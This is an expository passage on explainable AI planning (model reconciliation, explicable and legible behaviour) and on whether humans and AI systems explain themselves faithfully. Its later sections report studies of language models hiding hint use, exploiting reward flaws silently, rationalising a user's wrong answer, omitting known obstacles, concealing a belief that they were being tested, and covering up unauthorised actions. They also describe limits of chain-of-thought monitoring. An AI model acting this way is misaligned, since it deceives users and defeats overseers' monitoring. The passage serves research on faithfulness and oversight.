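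A plan is inexplicable when it is optimal in the agent's model but not in the person's:

```
cost(plan, A) = lowest possible cost in A
cost(plan, P) > lowest possible cost in P
```

Chakraborti and colleagues reason that someone with the same model and the same ability to plan would have found no better plan, so she would need no explanation. This assumes that people expect the best plan they can think of, but you expected the ten o'clock flight because your colleague usually takes it. Sreedharan and colleagues cover such cases with a broader measure, the distance between a plan and the nearest plan the person expects. Designers can define distance as a difference in cost, in the actions used or in something else.

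### Explanations as corrections

In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its plan and changes the person's model instead. The theory defines an explanation as a set of corrections that make the plan optimal in that model. Every correction must agree with the agent's own model, so the agent can't justify a detour by inventing a blocked road. The foil can be any other plan the person might have had in mind, because none of them is better than the agent's plan in the corrected model.

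Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that Fetch has to tuck in its arm before moving will think it wasted a step. Telling her about this requirement is enough to make the plan optimal in her model.

Suppose she later reads in the manual that Fetch must also lower its torso before it moves. This is true, but she doesn't know that Fetch lowers its torso whenever it tucks in its arm. She now thinks the plan is missing a step, so the explanation that satisfied her before no longer does. Fetch could have prevented this by telling her at the start that it has to lower its torso before moving and that tucking in its arm does that. Nothing else she could learn about the robot's model would then make this plan look wrong.

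Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the plan optimal for the person, and monotonic if no further correction can undo this. They compare four kinds:

| What the agent tells the person | Is the plan now optimal for her? | Could another correction undo this? |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference between the models | Yes | No |
| Only differences about actions in the plan | Not always | Yes |
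| The smallest complete set of corrections | Yes | Possibly |
| The smallest monotonic set of corrections | Yes | No |

The smallest complete explanation suits someone who is busy and will see only one plan. A monotonic explanation can be longer, but it is safer for people who work with the same robot for months and keep learning about it. It protects only against differences that exist when the robot gives it, so if Fetch's arm breaks later, its old explanations may fail.

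### Searching for the smallest explanation

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building, and a robot inside has to carry supplies to a storeroom. A commander outside tracks the robot on an old floor plan. As far as she knows, the short route takes 4 units of effort and the long one takes 7, where effort combines time and battery power. The robot has found rubble on the short route that it would have to climb over on every trip, which raises the effort to 10. It has also found a jammed door and a fallen wall, but neither is on or near the two routes.

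| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's model | 4 | 7 |
| Robot's model | 10 | 7 |

The robot takes the long route, which looks to the commander like a waste of 3. The search for the smallest complete explanation goes like this:

1. Start with the commander's model and check whether the long route is optimal. It isn't, because 7 is more than 4.
2. Make three new models, each with one correction. If she learns only about the door, or only about the wall, the routes still cost 4 and 7. If she learns about the rubble, they cost 10 and 7, and the long route is optimal.
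3. Stop, and give the correction that worked: "There is rubble on the short route."

If no single correction had worked, the search would have tried pairs and then all three. Because it tries smaller sets first, once it finds a set that works, no smaller set would have worked. To save time, it starts with corrections that affect either the agent's plan or the plan the person currently thinks best, so here it would try the correction about the rubble first.

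The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and checking which mistakes the commander could keep. The long route is still optimal if she stays wrong about the door, the wall or both, but not if she stays wrong about the rubble, so the search can skip every larger set of mistakes that includes the rubble. The largest set of mistakes she can safely keep is the door and the wall, so the robot has to tell her about the rubble. Both searches give the same answer because the door and the wall make no difference to either route.

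Three differences give 2³ = 8 possible models, and ten give 1,024. For every model it tests, the program has to find the optimal plan. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on four block-stacking problems, finding the smallest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The explanations were often much shorter than a full list of differences. When the models differed in ten ways, one to three corrections were enough in the block and rover problems. In delivery problems with five differences, however, the smallest complete explanation included four or five of them. The method doesn't shorten explanations much when most of the differences affect the plan. A quicker version, which doesn't check whether the plan is optimal, cut the time for two delivery problems from about 100 seconds to 36, but it gave three corrections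 where a complete explanation needed five.

### When conforming is cheaper

The robot could also take the short route, as the commander expects, and climb over the rubble. This costs 3 more per trip than the long route. Suppose that explaining costs 5, counting the robot's effort to send the message and the commander's effort to take it in, and that the robot has to do it only once. The total costs are:

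| Number of trips | Short route, no explanation | Long route, one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 + 5 = 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 + 5 = 26 |

Conforming takes less effort than explaining for a single trip, but more in total from the second trip on. In general, explaining saves effort once the extra effort of conforming on each trip, multiplied by the number of trips, exceeds the effort of giving the explanation.

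Sreedharan and colleagues use a more general formula, in which designers choose the weights a, b and c:

```
total cost = a × cost of the plan
           + b × cost of the explanation
           + c × penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the person
```

The penalty allows for a robot that neither conforms nor explains. If nobody is watching, c can be zero, and the robot should take the long route and say nothing. If the radio link is poor, b is high, and the robot should do more of what the commander expects. It can also compromise by choosing a slightly less efficient plan that needs a shorter explanation.

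Sreedharan and colleagues let a planner make this choice by treating an explanation as one more action that takes effort and changes what the person believes. The robot can then explain at the point in the plan where doing so takes the least effort. Its ordinary actions can inform people too. If the commander sees over a video link that the robot is struggling over the rubble on its first trip, she will expect it to take the long route next time, and it won't have to explain.

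The formula can overrate conforming, because conforming leaves the person's mistake uncorrected. If the robot quietly takes the short route, the commander may later send a medical team that way. If the assistant books the ten o'clock flight because you expect it to, you may never find out that the client could have talked at nine. Designers could count such losses against the plan, but only if the agent can foresee how people will act on their mistaken beliefs.

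Sometimes the agent can't conform, for example if the rubble fills the corridor. For tasks an agent repeats often, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings so that the expected plan becomes a good one. Clearing the rubble once would bring the short route back down to 4.

### Testing the theory on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas with students in a simulated search-and-rescue task. In the first of two studies, 22 students played the robot. Each had an accurate map and had to justify 12 plans to a teammate whose map was outdated, by marking changes on that map. Twelve students only had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as they needed,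 and most of their explanations marked only the fewest changes needed to show this.

Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people often work out such explanations naturally. The instructions probably contributed a lot to this result, since they required everyone to mark changes on a map and one group to keep the changes few. Even so, many students added written notes. Some compared the plan's cost with a particular alternative's. Others left out facts the teammate could infer from seeing the plan succeed, such as that a corridor must be clear if the robot got through it.

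In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. They saw a robot's route on each of 12 maps and had to say whether it was the best route or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation appeared as changes to their map. The great majority of those who asked then answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

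The study shows that people can use corrections to a map to judge a route. It doesn't show that model reconciliation works better than other ways of explaining, because no group received a different kind of explanation, such as a paragraph of text. The experimenters also knew what was on each participant's map, whereas a robot at work would have to guess what its commander believes.

Participants asked for explanations considerably less often when the route was already optimal on their own map, which supports the idea that behaving as expected can replace explaining. But they still asked for one in about a third of those cases. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, since a wrong answer carried a larger penalty than a question, and to the effort of checking a route. Their count of cases is puzzling because 27 people judging 12 maps would make 324 judgments, but the comparison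 lists 447.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much conforming to expectations raises a plan's cost. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that fully matched expectations had a cost of 16 and needed none. The plans came partly from different maps, which may explain some of the difference in cost.

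### Legible and predictable behaviour

Behaviour can also make explanations unnecessary by showing people what an agent is trying to do. Sreedharan and colleagues call behaviour legible if it reduces an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, or about any other part of its model. Behaviour is more legible when fewer goals are compatible with it. If a robot walks down the middle of a hall with three doors at the far end, an observer can't tell which door it is heading for until the last moment. If it moves towards the left wall straight away, she can rule out the other two doors early.

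Predictable behaviour is for an observer who knows the goal but not how the agent will reach it. Its score depends on how many ways of finishing the task she still considers possible:

```
predictability = 1 / number of ways the agent could finish
```

If four equally good routes to the left door remain after the robot's first step, the score is 1/4. If its first step leaves only one, the score is 1, and she can plan around it. In the first case, all four routes may look sensible to her, so behaviour can be explicable without being predictable. A robot that sets off on a strange detour with only one way out is predictable but not explicable.

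Explicable behaviour means people don't have to ask why an agent did something, legible behaviour lets them see what it is trying to do, and predictable behaviour lets them anticipate what it will do next. Software can have these properties too. A coding agent that writes a test for a bug before changing anything else shows which bug it is trying to fix. If a booking assistant always reserves a flight before looking for a hotel, you know when to object to the flight.

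Like explicable behaviour, legible and predictable behaviour can take extra effort. The robot's path along the left wall may be longer, and the observer would learn just as much from hearing "I'm going to the left door". An agent can also make itself more predictable by promising to do some things in a set order and leaving the other details open. For example, an assistant might say that it won't pay for a hotel until you have approved the flight. The promise only helps if the assistant keeps it, as with Klara's implied promise to the book club.

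Legible behaviour also works only if the observer is already considering the right goal. If the robot is going to the left wall to recharge, but she thinks it is heading for one of the doors, its early turn will mislead her.

### Pointing and symbols

An agent can explain by pointing to something or by using symbols. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation "pointing" when the explainer draws attention to a feature that both parties can see, as when a program highlights the part of a photograph that led it to the label "dog". A symbolic explanation uses words or other symbols that both parties understand.

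Pointing works well for a single image but badly for a series of decisions. Sreedharan and colleagues mention explaining an unexpectedly early flight, where pointing would mean going back over the relevant parts of everything the two people had seen together. Saying "The client can talk at nine" is much shorter. Similarly, the commander can't tell from a photograph of rubble which corridor it is in or how it affects the route.

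People invent words for things they would otherwise have to demonstrate. Basketball players say "pick and roll" for a sequence of movements by two players that would take a while to act out. But symbols save effort only after the recipient has learned them.

### Knowing what the person believes

Chakraborti and colleagues' original method assumes that the agent knows the person's model exactly, so that P' is the same as P. In practice, the robot may be unsure whether the commander has heard about a blocked corridor. If the robot is unsure about k such facts, the commander could have any of 2ᵏ models.

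Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to find one explanation that works for all the possible models. The robot combines them into two extreme models, a harder one that includes every uncertain obstacle and an easier one that includes none of them. If the plan works in the harder model, it works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the easier model, where other plans face the fewest obstacles, no other plan is better in any of the possible models. The robot therefore has to test only the two extreme models, however many are possible.

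However, such explanations may tell people things they already know. In one of the book's examples, the robot is uncertain about four things, which gives 16 possible models. Three corrections cover all 16, but the commander already knows one of the three. The robot can avoid this by asking, "Do you know that this path has collapsed?" If the answer makes its plan optimal in every remaining model, it needn't explain anything. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that leaving someone's other mistakes uncorrected in this way might count as lying by omission.

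Newer work relies more on conversation. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose that a household robot should remember its dealings with each user and explain whatever is most likely to be new to them. In their example, a robot puts a birthday cake on the patio because it is too big for the fridge and the evening is cool. The user asks why it is outside. They may not know that the cake is too big, or that it is cool outside, or they may know both and still think the patio is the wrong place for it. If they complained about the size of the fridge an hour ago, the robot should probably mention the temperature. But the robot's memory records what people have said and done, and they may have forgotten it or changed their minds.

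*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) goes further and does without an explicit model of the user, arguing that users would find it too much trouble to tell an assistive robot everything they believe. A language model receives the user's question, along with the robot's information about objects and its surroundings, and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from that information. If someone asks why the robot hasn't brought a mug, the language model might infer that the user doesn't know the mug is missing from the robot's list of objects. This is far more practical than listing every possible model, but it gives up the guarantee that the explanation will make the plan optimal for the user. If the prediction is wrong, the robot will explain something the user already knew.

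Every method that corrects only the person's model has another weakness, because the agent may be the one that is wrong. An assistant relying on an outdated calendar, for example, will try to persuade you that the calendar is right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. It begins when the person interrupts the robot or does something that contradicts the robot's expectations. If you set your alarm for eight after the assistant has booked the seven o'clock flight, the assistant should ask whether your plans have changed.

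### Sharing a vocabulary

The commander understands "There is rubble on the short route" because she and the robot both divide the building into routes and obstacles. An agent that learns from raw data may represent the world in ways that match no human words. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a translation out of concepts the user supplies. They use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character must reach a key without touching a skull. A user could name a concept such as "next to the skull" and pick out screens that do and don't show it. A program then learns to recognise the concept.

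With enough concepts, the program can build a small planning model in the user's words and use it to generate explanations. The model has to be accurate only for situations close to the plan in question. The program also estimates how likely its explanation is to be right, since it may misidentify some screens. If the user's list of concepts is too short to explain the agent's behaviour, the program looks for more.

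Language models let users ask questions and get answers in ordinary language, but that may not solve this problem. In Moorman and colleagues' system, a language model handles the conversation, while the robot plans with a list of facts and actions written in a standard planning language. "The door is locked" therefore corresponds to a definite entry in that list. An agent that uses a language model to choose its actions may have no such list. You can understand its words, but you can't assume that they refer to anything that influenced its choice.

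Engineers can narrow the gap by making such an agent write down its goal and assumptions before it acts, and having other software use that record. If the booking program takes the meeting time from the record, changing "nine" to "one" will change the search for flights, but if the agent writes the record only for you to read, the correction may not affect the search.

### Following the inference

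Even a person with a perfect model of the agent may not see that its plan is the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 method assumes that the person can plan as well as the agent. But the students who asked for explanations were sometimes asking about routes that were already optimal on their own maps, which suggests that people can't always do this. Those routes were simple to plan compared with a week's travel for a whole company.

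*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, separates failures of inference from differences between the person's model and the agent's. Correcting facts doesn't help someone who has the right facts but can't work out what follows from them. The agent can instead let her name an alternative and show her what is wrong with it, or explain the plan using a version of the problem without the irrelevant details. Suppose you know every departure time and still can't see why the assistant booked the seven o'clock flight. It could tell you that the ten o'clock flight lands after the last connecting train leaves.

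For some problems, computers can't do the inference reliably either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as a tank whose water level rises while a controller opens and closes valves. No algorithm can decide for every problem of this kind whether a plan exists, so a definition of explanation that requires proof that the plan is optimal is too strict.

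Sarwar uses standards that a program can meet more often. If a user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, the program adds that demand to the problem, looks for a new plan and compares it with the original. If it can show that a task is impossible, it looks for a small set of conflicting requirements and corrects the user's model to include the conflict.

Comparing particular alternatives is also realistic for agents built on language models, which usually can't prove that their plans are optimal. If you ask a travel assistant why it didn't choose the ten o'clock flight, it can search for a trip that includes that flight and show you both itineraries. You can see that the ten o'clock flight is sixty euros cheaper but arrives too late for the client's call, and decide whether the call is worth sixty euros. The comparison won't tell you whether there was a better flight that neither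 of you considered.

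## Whether explanations of oneself are true, in people and in AI systems

Comparing two itineraries can show you that the seven o'clock flight is better than the ten o'clock one, but not why the AI assistant chose it. You usually depend on the assistant's own account for that, just as you depend on your colleague's when she makes the booking. But psychologists have found that people sometimes sincerely give false reasons for what they did, and AI researchers have found that language models often leave out or misdescribe what led to their answers.

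### Faithful, plausible and satisfying explanations

A faithful explanation cites what actually caused the behaviour. An explanation is plausible if the recipient finds it believable, and satisfying if she is content with it. Suppose the assistant's developer earns a commission from one airline, and the assistant chose the seven o'clock flight only for that reason. "We earn a commission on this flight" would be faithful and plausible, but it wouldn't satisfy you. "Your calendar shows a meeting at nine" would be plausible and satisfying, but unfaithful even if the meeting was real, because it had nothing to do with the choice. If the assistant had instead chosen the flight because it misread a fare in yen as euros, the faithful explanation might be too odd for you to believe.

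An explanation can be unfaithful without being a lie, because people who confabulate believe the false accounts they give. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to be sincere, so researchers usually ask only whether its account matches the process that led to its output.

You can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Sheh and Monteath (2026, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*) point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, much as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and that only one of them matches how the system decided. They call an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from somewhere else, such as a second program that watches the first. A rationalisation can fit every decision seen so far and still not fit the next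 one.

### Testing an explanation by changing the facts

The requirement that Sreedharan and colleagues call soundness suggests a test. Remove the condition that the explanation cites, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. If a bank's software refuses a loan and gives the lack of collateral as its reason, the bank can run the same application again with collateral added:

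```
without collateral, all else equal  ->  refused
with collateral,    all else equal  ->  approved
```

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and gives lack of collateral as the reason. If it approves the same application with collateral added, the explanation passes. If it refuses both applications, the explanation may be false, or the applicant's income may also be too low. If either problem is enough for a refusal, the lack of collateral was a real reason, even though adding collateral alone doesn't change the decision. The bank can check this by raising the income on the application and then trying it with and without collateral. The applicant still has grounds for complaint, because the explanation led her to expect a loan once she had found collateral.

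An explanation can also pass the test and leave out something important. Suppose the software requires collateral only from people in certain postcodes. Adding collateral still turns the refusal into an approval. To find the omission, the bank has to change something the explanation doesn't mention. If the same applicant would get the loan without collateral at a different address, her postcode affected the decision and the explanation left it out.

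Most of the experiments below use this second form of the test. Researchers introduce something they expect to influence a choice, check that it does, and see whether the person or the AI system mentions it. They can run the same case twice on an AI system, but a person would remember the first time, so psychologists usually compare groups of people who faced slightly different situations.

### How well people know their own reasons

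In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

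In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered what seemed to be unrelated questions. For example, some students memorised "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make them think of Tide. On average, such word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them.

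Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for one that would commonly lead to such behaviour, much as an observer would. Part of the evidence came from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which students read a job applicant's file and judged her. Some read, for instance, that she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students then estimated how much each fact had affected their judgments. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how much such facts would affect someone. The two sets of estimates were very similar, and neither matched the real effects except in judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

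Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, it is still worth asking your colleague about the early flight. They accept that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they were paying attention to and planning. Your colleague knows that the client offered to talk at nine, and you don't. But she may be no better than you at judging whether this offer or her fear of missing planes influenced her more.

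Critics have questioned whether the experiments show even this much. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the researchers could see the influence only by comparing groups, which no participant could do. In the detergent study, for example, if word pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the people who gave it after seeing the word pair would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation for those people, and nobody can identify them.

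Another objection, which Ben Newell and David Shanks raised in a 2014 review, is that position probably didn't affect the shoppers' choices directly. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. They would then have favored pairs on the right because they looked at those last. Their explanation would be incomplete but not invented, since they would still have been judging quality, as they said.

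Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what is in their minds while they work on a task. People are less reliable when asked later or about something they never consciously considered. A person who compares two flights step by step has thoughts to report, but someone who picks a seat without thinking has to reconstruct a reason.

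### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the difficulty with groups by getting people to give explanations that could not be true of them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

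Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no higher than 26 per cent. The others explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared these explanations with those for unswitched photographs and found no significant differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were. They called the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". Most participants who had noticed nothing were confident that they would notice such a trick.

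Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later found the same effect with opinions, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate how much they agreed with statements about moral questions, and secretly reversed the meaning of two. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many of them argued for it.

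These experiments show that people can sincerely give a detailed, false explanation without noticing that anything is wrong, but they don't show that people's ordinary explanations are false. The true and false explanations sounded alike, so a listener can't tell them apart that way, but this doesn't make the true ones worthless. The question was also misleading. Someone who trusts the experimenter and is looking at a photograph may take "why did you choose her?" as a request to say what is attractive about the woman in it, and can answer that accurately.

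People can also do better with help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants to describe carefully how they had decided. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. Their ordinary inattention therefore doesn't mean that they couldn't access the information.

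These studies give more reason to doubt some explanations than others. People are most likely to be wrong about their reasons when they chose quickly between similar options, based on a general impression, and nobody asked them about it at the time. They are more likely to be right about a plan they worked out in steps. You therefore have more reason to believe your colleague's account of the client's offer than you would her explanation of why she picked seat 14C rather than 15C.

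### What language models leave out

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer, but this text doesn't always show how the model reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long obsolete. They gave the models some example questions before the real one, and in one version ordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. Influences like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answers they had nudged the models towards, and only one mentioned the influence.

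Companies have since developed reasoning models, which they train to work through problems at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether this reasoning was any more faithful. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. For one hint, they told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. For another, they put the answer in data attached to the question, and for a third, they told the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

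Chen and colleagues looked at cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one when the hint was added. The hint had almost certainly caused the change, and they adjusted for switches that could have happened by chance. Claude mentioned using the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space.

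Further training, which rewarded Claude for correct answers to demanding problems, made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement stopped when Claude was mentioning hints 28 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In another experiment, researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain incorrect answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

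This is a hard test because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, just as someone who overhears the answer to a quiz question doesn't need to work it out on paper. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a July 2025 digest of AI safety research, reports that reading a model's chain of thought remained an effective way to monitor it when the task required several steps of reasoning. The model needs the text to reach the answer in such tasks, so the text is more likely to include what led to it.

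This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A booking assistant built on such a model might choose the right flight for you but write down very little of what led to the choice.

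### A model's account of its own arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also compared a model's explanation with what happened inside it. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, and another worked out that it ends in 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The network combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

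This explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected. The model gave the usual account of how someone adds two numbers, which appeared many times in its training data. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately. There is no sign that the model was hiding its real method.

In another, more worrying example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down. The model couldn't calculate the cosine unaided, and the researchers told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. It worked backwards from 4, reported a cosine of about 0.8, and presented the calculation as if it supported the answer. A reader who hadn't traced the computation would have taken this as an independent check. If you ask an assistant to confirm that a meeting is at nine when it isn't, a similar process could produce a list of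 steps that supports your mistake.

### Leaving out obstacles

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out, even when everything in it is true. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of what models report when something, such as a missing file, prevents them from completing a task as intended. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The omissions increased in two of the tests, although the models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

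Suppose the booking assistant tries to open the client's latest email, fails, and relies on the calendar instead. If it tells you that it chose the seven o'clock flight because the calendar shows a meeting at nine, it gives the real reason for the booking but leaves out the failure to open the email, which would have made you check the time. The test with the collateral wouldn't reveal this omission, because removing the calendar entry would change the booking.

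The model that added 36 and 59 seems to have had no usable information about its own method, but a model that has just received an error message has the information it leaves out. The effect of the extra instructions suggests that it can also report that information. Developers can therefore reduce such omissions by changing what they ask for and reward, even if they can't yet give models accurate knowledge of their own processing.

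### Whether models can learn to report on themselves

Lindsey tested whether language models can detect their own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study that Anthropic published. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a particular concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. When he had injected nothing, it almost never reported an injected thought. The model could not have worked out the right answer from the conversation alone, so it must have had some access to its internal state,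 though that access was unreliable.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for using it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, which is a kind of self-knowledge. But Lindsey could make it claim an action it hadn't intended by altering that state, much as Johansson and Hall did with people by switching a photograph.

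Developers can also train models to report what influences them. In 2025 Turpin and others tried this with a method they called verbalisation fine-tuning. They first trained a model to mention when a cue in the question had affected its answer, then put it through training in which it could earn rewards by exploiting such cues. The final model exploited a cue without saying so in 6 per cent of its answers, compared with 88 per cent when the first step was skipped. It still exploited the cues, but it usually mentioned them. The result is encouraging, though the researchers knew which cues to look for, and a model that has learned to mention one kind of influence may not mention others.

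In April 2026, researchers announced another method, introspection adapters, on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The method trains a language model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a purpose. This could help reveal habits that a person can't detect from a single decision. If fine-tuning had taught the booking assistant to favour one airline, for example, a working adapter would let it report the habit before you had taken enough flights to notice.

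A different approach is to have a second model translate the first one's activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how this works:

1. One model, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. Another model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the original activations.
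3. Training rewards both models when the recreated activations are close to the original ones.

A description that leaves out important information makes the final reconstruction step harder, so the descriptions become more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A false detail may survive if it doesn't interfere with the reconstruction, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

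They used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, reports that the descriptions indicated such a belief more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in seven of those the model never mentioned it. The rate in ordinary conversations, used for comparison, was 4 per cent, so a rate just above 5 per cent in an evaluation would be weak evidence by itself. Better evidence is that the rate moved in the expected direction when researchers made the tests more realistic or altered the model's activations.

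Even a correct description of activations may not explain behaviour. It might show that the booking assistant's network represented your nine o'clock meeting when it chose the flight, but the network could have represented the meeting without using it. To find out whether it did, someone would have to change that representation and see whether the booking changed. The assistant also isn't explaining itself when another model reads its activations. The method is more like a brain scan than an answer to "why did you do that?", though people could use it to check the assistant's answer.

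Lindsey says his team at Anthropic now gives priority to this kind of work because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and more practical to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

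### Whether a plausible account is enough

Sheh and Monteath argue that, since faithful explanations are hard to get, not everyone needs them. An explanation for an ordinary user can be a rationalisation, they say, as long as it plausibly accounts for the behaviour that the user is likely to see. They suggest that an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one. They require the real reason when someone is investigating an accident, checking whether a system complies with the law, correcting faults or predicting what critical systems will do. Their examples come from the AI of the late 2010s, such as image classifiers and decision trees, but the proposal applies just as well to language models.

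These uses are harder to separate than the proposal suggests, because the people who work with a system every day are often the first to investigate its faults. In one of the proposal's examples, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way round a building, and it answers that Fred told it to go that way last week. If this is only a plausible story, the user may ask Fred to withdraw an instruction that never had any effect. The robot will keep taking the long way, and the user, who only wanted to be comfortable with it, will be trying to correct a fault with the wrong information.

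Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends a similar view about moral decisions. He argues that nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches a decision, so people should judge its moral reasoning by whether the reasons it offers are coherent and ethically sound. He calls an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it justifies the output well without revealing what caused it. He adds that people often make moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterwards. Even if it is unfair to ask more of machines than of people, this similarity doesn't make the explanations of either more informative.

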